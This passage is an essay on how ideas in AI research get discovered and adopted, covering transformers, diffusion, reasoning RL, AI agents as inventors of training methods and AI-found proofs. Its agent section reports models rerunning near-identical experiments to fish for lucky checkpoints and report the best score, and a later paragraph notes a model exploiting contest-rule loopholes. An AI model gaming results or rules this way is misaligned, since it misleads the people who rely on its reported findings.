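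They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, and to reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much. If the trend continues to the scale of 2023, switching to transformers reduces the computation needed by a factor of 352. The switch and a better balance between model size and amount of data together account for 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Those gains total 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

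The reason is that the two methods improve at different rates. Suppose that the avoidable part of the error falls as C<sup>−α</sup> for an old method and as C<sup>−β</sup> for a new one, where C is the amount of computation and β is larger than α. The saving from switching then grows as

C<sup>1 − α/β</sup>.

If α is three-quarters of β, using 10,000 times as much computation multiplies the saving by ten, so a method that needs twice as much computation as its rival in a small test would need only a fifth as much at the larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such methods may exist and would be hard to spot early. A laboratory that drops whatever does worse in small tests then faces the equivalent of a fitness valley, and it needs a theory or a large budget to cross it.

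These results rest on a long extrapolation from small models, and the 352 is sensitive to the measured rates. Better settings might also improve the LSTM, since researchers have spent much more effort tuning transformers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were working at ever larger scale. If they had been short of chips, they might have found more ideas that help small models.

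The comparison still helps to estimate when the transformer could have become practical. The 7.9-fold total gain applies to training runs of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations. A 1991 workstation performing 10 million operations a second would have needed three years for one such run, but a 2005 desktop computer performing 5 billion would have needed a little over two days. Hardware therefore explains the first part of the delay quite well. By 2005, a student who knew the whole modern recipe could have seen a worthwhile gain. But nobody knew it, and assembling it took many small discoveries about optimisation and normalisation, so the difficulty of finding the design seems the better explanation for the last decade or so of the delay.

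### Images from noise, and rewards for reasoning

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. The training program takes an image x<sub>0</sub>, mixes it with random noise ε,

x = √a x<sub>0</sub> + √(1 − a) ε,

and trains a network to predict ε from the mixture, for values of a between 0 and 1. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced the method in 2015, borrowing from the physics of diffusion, but their images were poor. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel got much better ones from a simpler training objective and a better network. A year later Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol surpassed the leading rival, in which one network makes images while another tries to detect the fakes.

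Hardware does not explain this delay. Ho and colleagues trained their model of small images in about 11 hours on equipment they compared to eight graphics cards, so a well-funded laboratory could have trained it in a few days in 2015. Researchers needed time to work out the details, and the rival method had drawn most of the attention since 2014. That preference was reasonable at the time, because the rival method made sharp images in one pass, while diffusion needed about a thousand.

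Reinforcement learning on written reasoning uses an older rule. A language model writes out a solution y, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward r, and training moves the parameters in the direction

(r − b) ∇ log p(y),

where p(y) is the probability the model gave to that solution and b is the average reward. Solutions that do better than average become more likely. Williams published the rule in 1992, but it is useless for mathematics until a model sometimes gets the answer right, which took large networks and trillions of words. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a language model write out its reasoning and trained it further on the attempts that reached the right answer. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model of this kind, in September 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change was worth about ten times as much initial training. Two years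 is a short wait for so large a gain, and companies may have spent most of it working on the idea in private.

### Ideas that nobody can count

The table can include only ideas that researchers have adopted, so an idea that became testable in 2016 can appear in a 2026 table only if its delay was ten years or less. This limit could make delays seem to have shrunk from decades to a few years even if they have not.

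This bias can be large. Suppose the average delay is 20 years and each idea has the same chance of being adopted in every year. After ten years, researchers will have adopted about 39 percent of the ideas, and the average delay among those will be only 4.6 years. The same effect shortened the waits in Hanson's lock example, where only successful attempts counted. The recent entries are therefore weak evidence that researchers have become quicker to adopt ideas.

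The table omits ideas that nobody has yet thought of and ideas that were published but ignored. These may be harder to find than any it includes, so the table can't rule out that AI still lacks something very hard to discover. Measures of progress have a similar bias. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports researcher Katja Grace's warning that her estimates of algorithmic progress were optimistic, partly because fast-moving problems attract notice and problems with good measures probably improve faster.

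### AI agents as inventors of training methods

Until recently people did all this searching, but AI agents now do part of it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method. Epoch compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to improve on and no internet access.

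GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous count. It also slowed training, and at equal running times the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments and reported the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If someone reruns a useless method 20 times, the best result will typically be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average by luck.

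Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did better but still fell short. One of them, Fable 5.1, began to rebuild the human method but gave up after several experiments went badly, as a population facing a fitness valley would. Even with the paper in its training data, an agent still had to get every detail of the method working before the gain appeared.

This was one test with one target, so it is a rough guide at best. Two other case studies support the same conclusion. Agents did all the engineering on the central questions of two unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* contrasts such projects with narrower tasks whose results are easy to verify, where agents now make progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that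 these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Proofs of long-open problems

In mathematics, AI systems have done far better at finding what people had missed. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 370 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) explains that the conjecture concerns problems with many constraints, and that some of these problems are extremely hard to approximate even poorly. Specialists had worked on the conjecture for more than twenty years, and three of them rushed out a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the proof.

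The proof depends on a new code, a redundant way of writing an answer so that a few spot checks reveal errors. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent much of her career on the conjecture, calls the code "completely new" and "bizarre" in messages quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She says it is neither of the two codes that specialists had relied on, though she still suspects that a more natural one would work. The search reached a kind of code that experts' taste had discouraged them from trying.

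On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, notes that Alpöge found it with Claude over months of expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. It was released as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A version of only 76,000 lines appeared five days later, so the first route was evidently far from the shortest. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports checks that confirmed both versions.

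Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture by Valiant, who also developed the theory of evolvability. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) describes the conjecture as a warm-up for the more famous P ≠ NP. The two proofs give bounds of different strength, which suggests that they use different arguments. As with backpropagation, a second discovery makes luck a less likely explanation, though both companies' systems had learned from much the same literature.

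### Why a checkable goal may matter

A reliable check lets a searcher make many bad guesses with little effort. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a real solution. If a test wrongly passes 5 percent of the useless ones, it will produce about 50 false successes alongside the real one, and someone has to tell them apart. A proof checker that rejects every invalid proof leaves only the real one, so an agent can make thousands of attempts without a person reading any of the failures.

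The check still has to test the right thing. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

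A machine could also check progress on Epoch's task, which had a numerical score, but each score took an expensive training run and varied by chance, while Lean gives the same result every time. Lean can also check each intermediate result of a long proof separately, so partial progress can be confirmed, whereas half of a training method may show no gain at all.

Other differences make the two cases harder to compare. Epoch chose its target in advance, whereas announcements of proofs don't include how many problems the same systems failed to solve. The companies probably also used stronger models and far more computation, and Alpöge supplied expert guidance.

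Results from AI research with clearer goals are at least consistent with the explanation. In one public contest, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* credits people with the deep contributions, such as the Muon optimiser, which cut training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. But it also reports that contestants made four recent improvements with help from AI systems. In a similar contest for image classifiers, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 set the best result and exploited loopholes in the rules.

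A reliable check would also reduce the influence of fashion. Lean accepts any valid proof, however strange its code looks to specialists, but no such check could have shown readers of a 1988 paper that its shortcuts would matter at 34 layers. Agents could shorten such delays by trying neglected ideas from old papers, since a trial takes far less effort than devoting a researcher's career to an idea, although models trained on the literature may also pick up its prejudices. Agents can help less with gains that appear only at large scale, because someone still has to pay for the large experiment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major shifts in method, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Several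 of the ideas in the table that took longest to adopt were major shifts of this kind.
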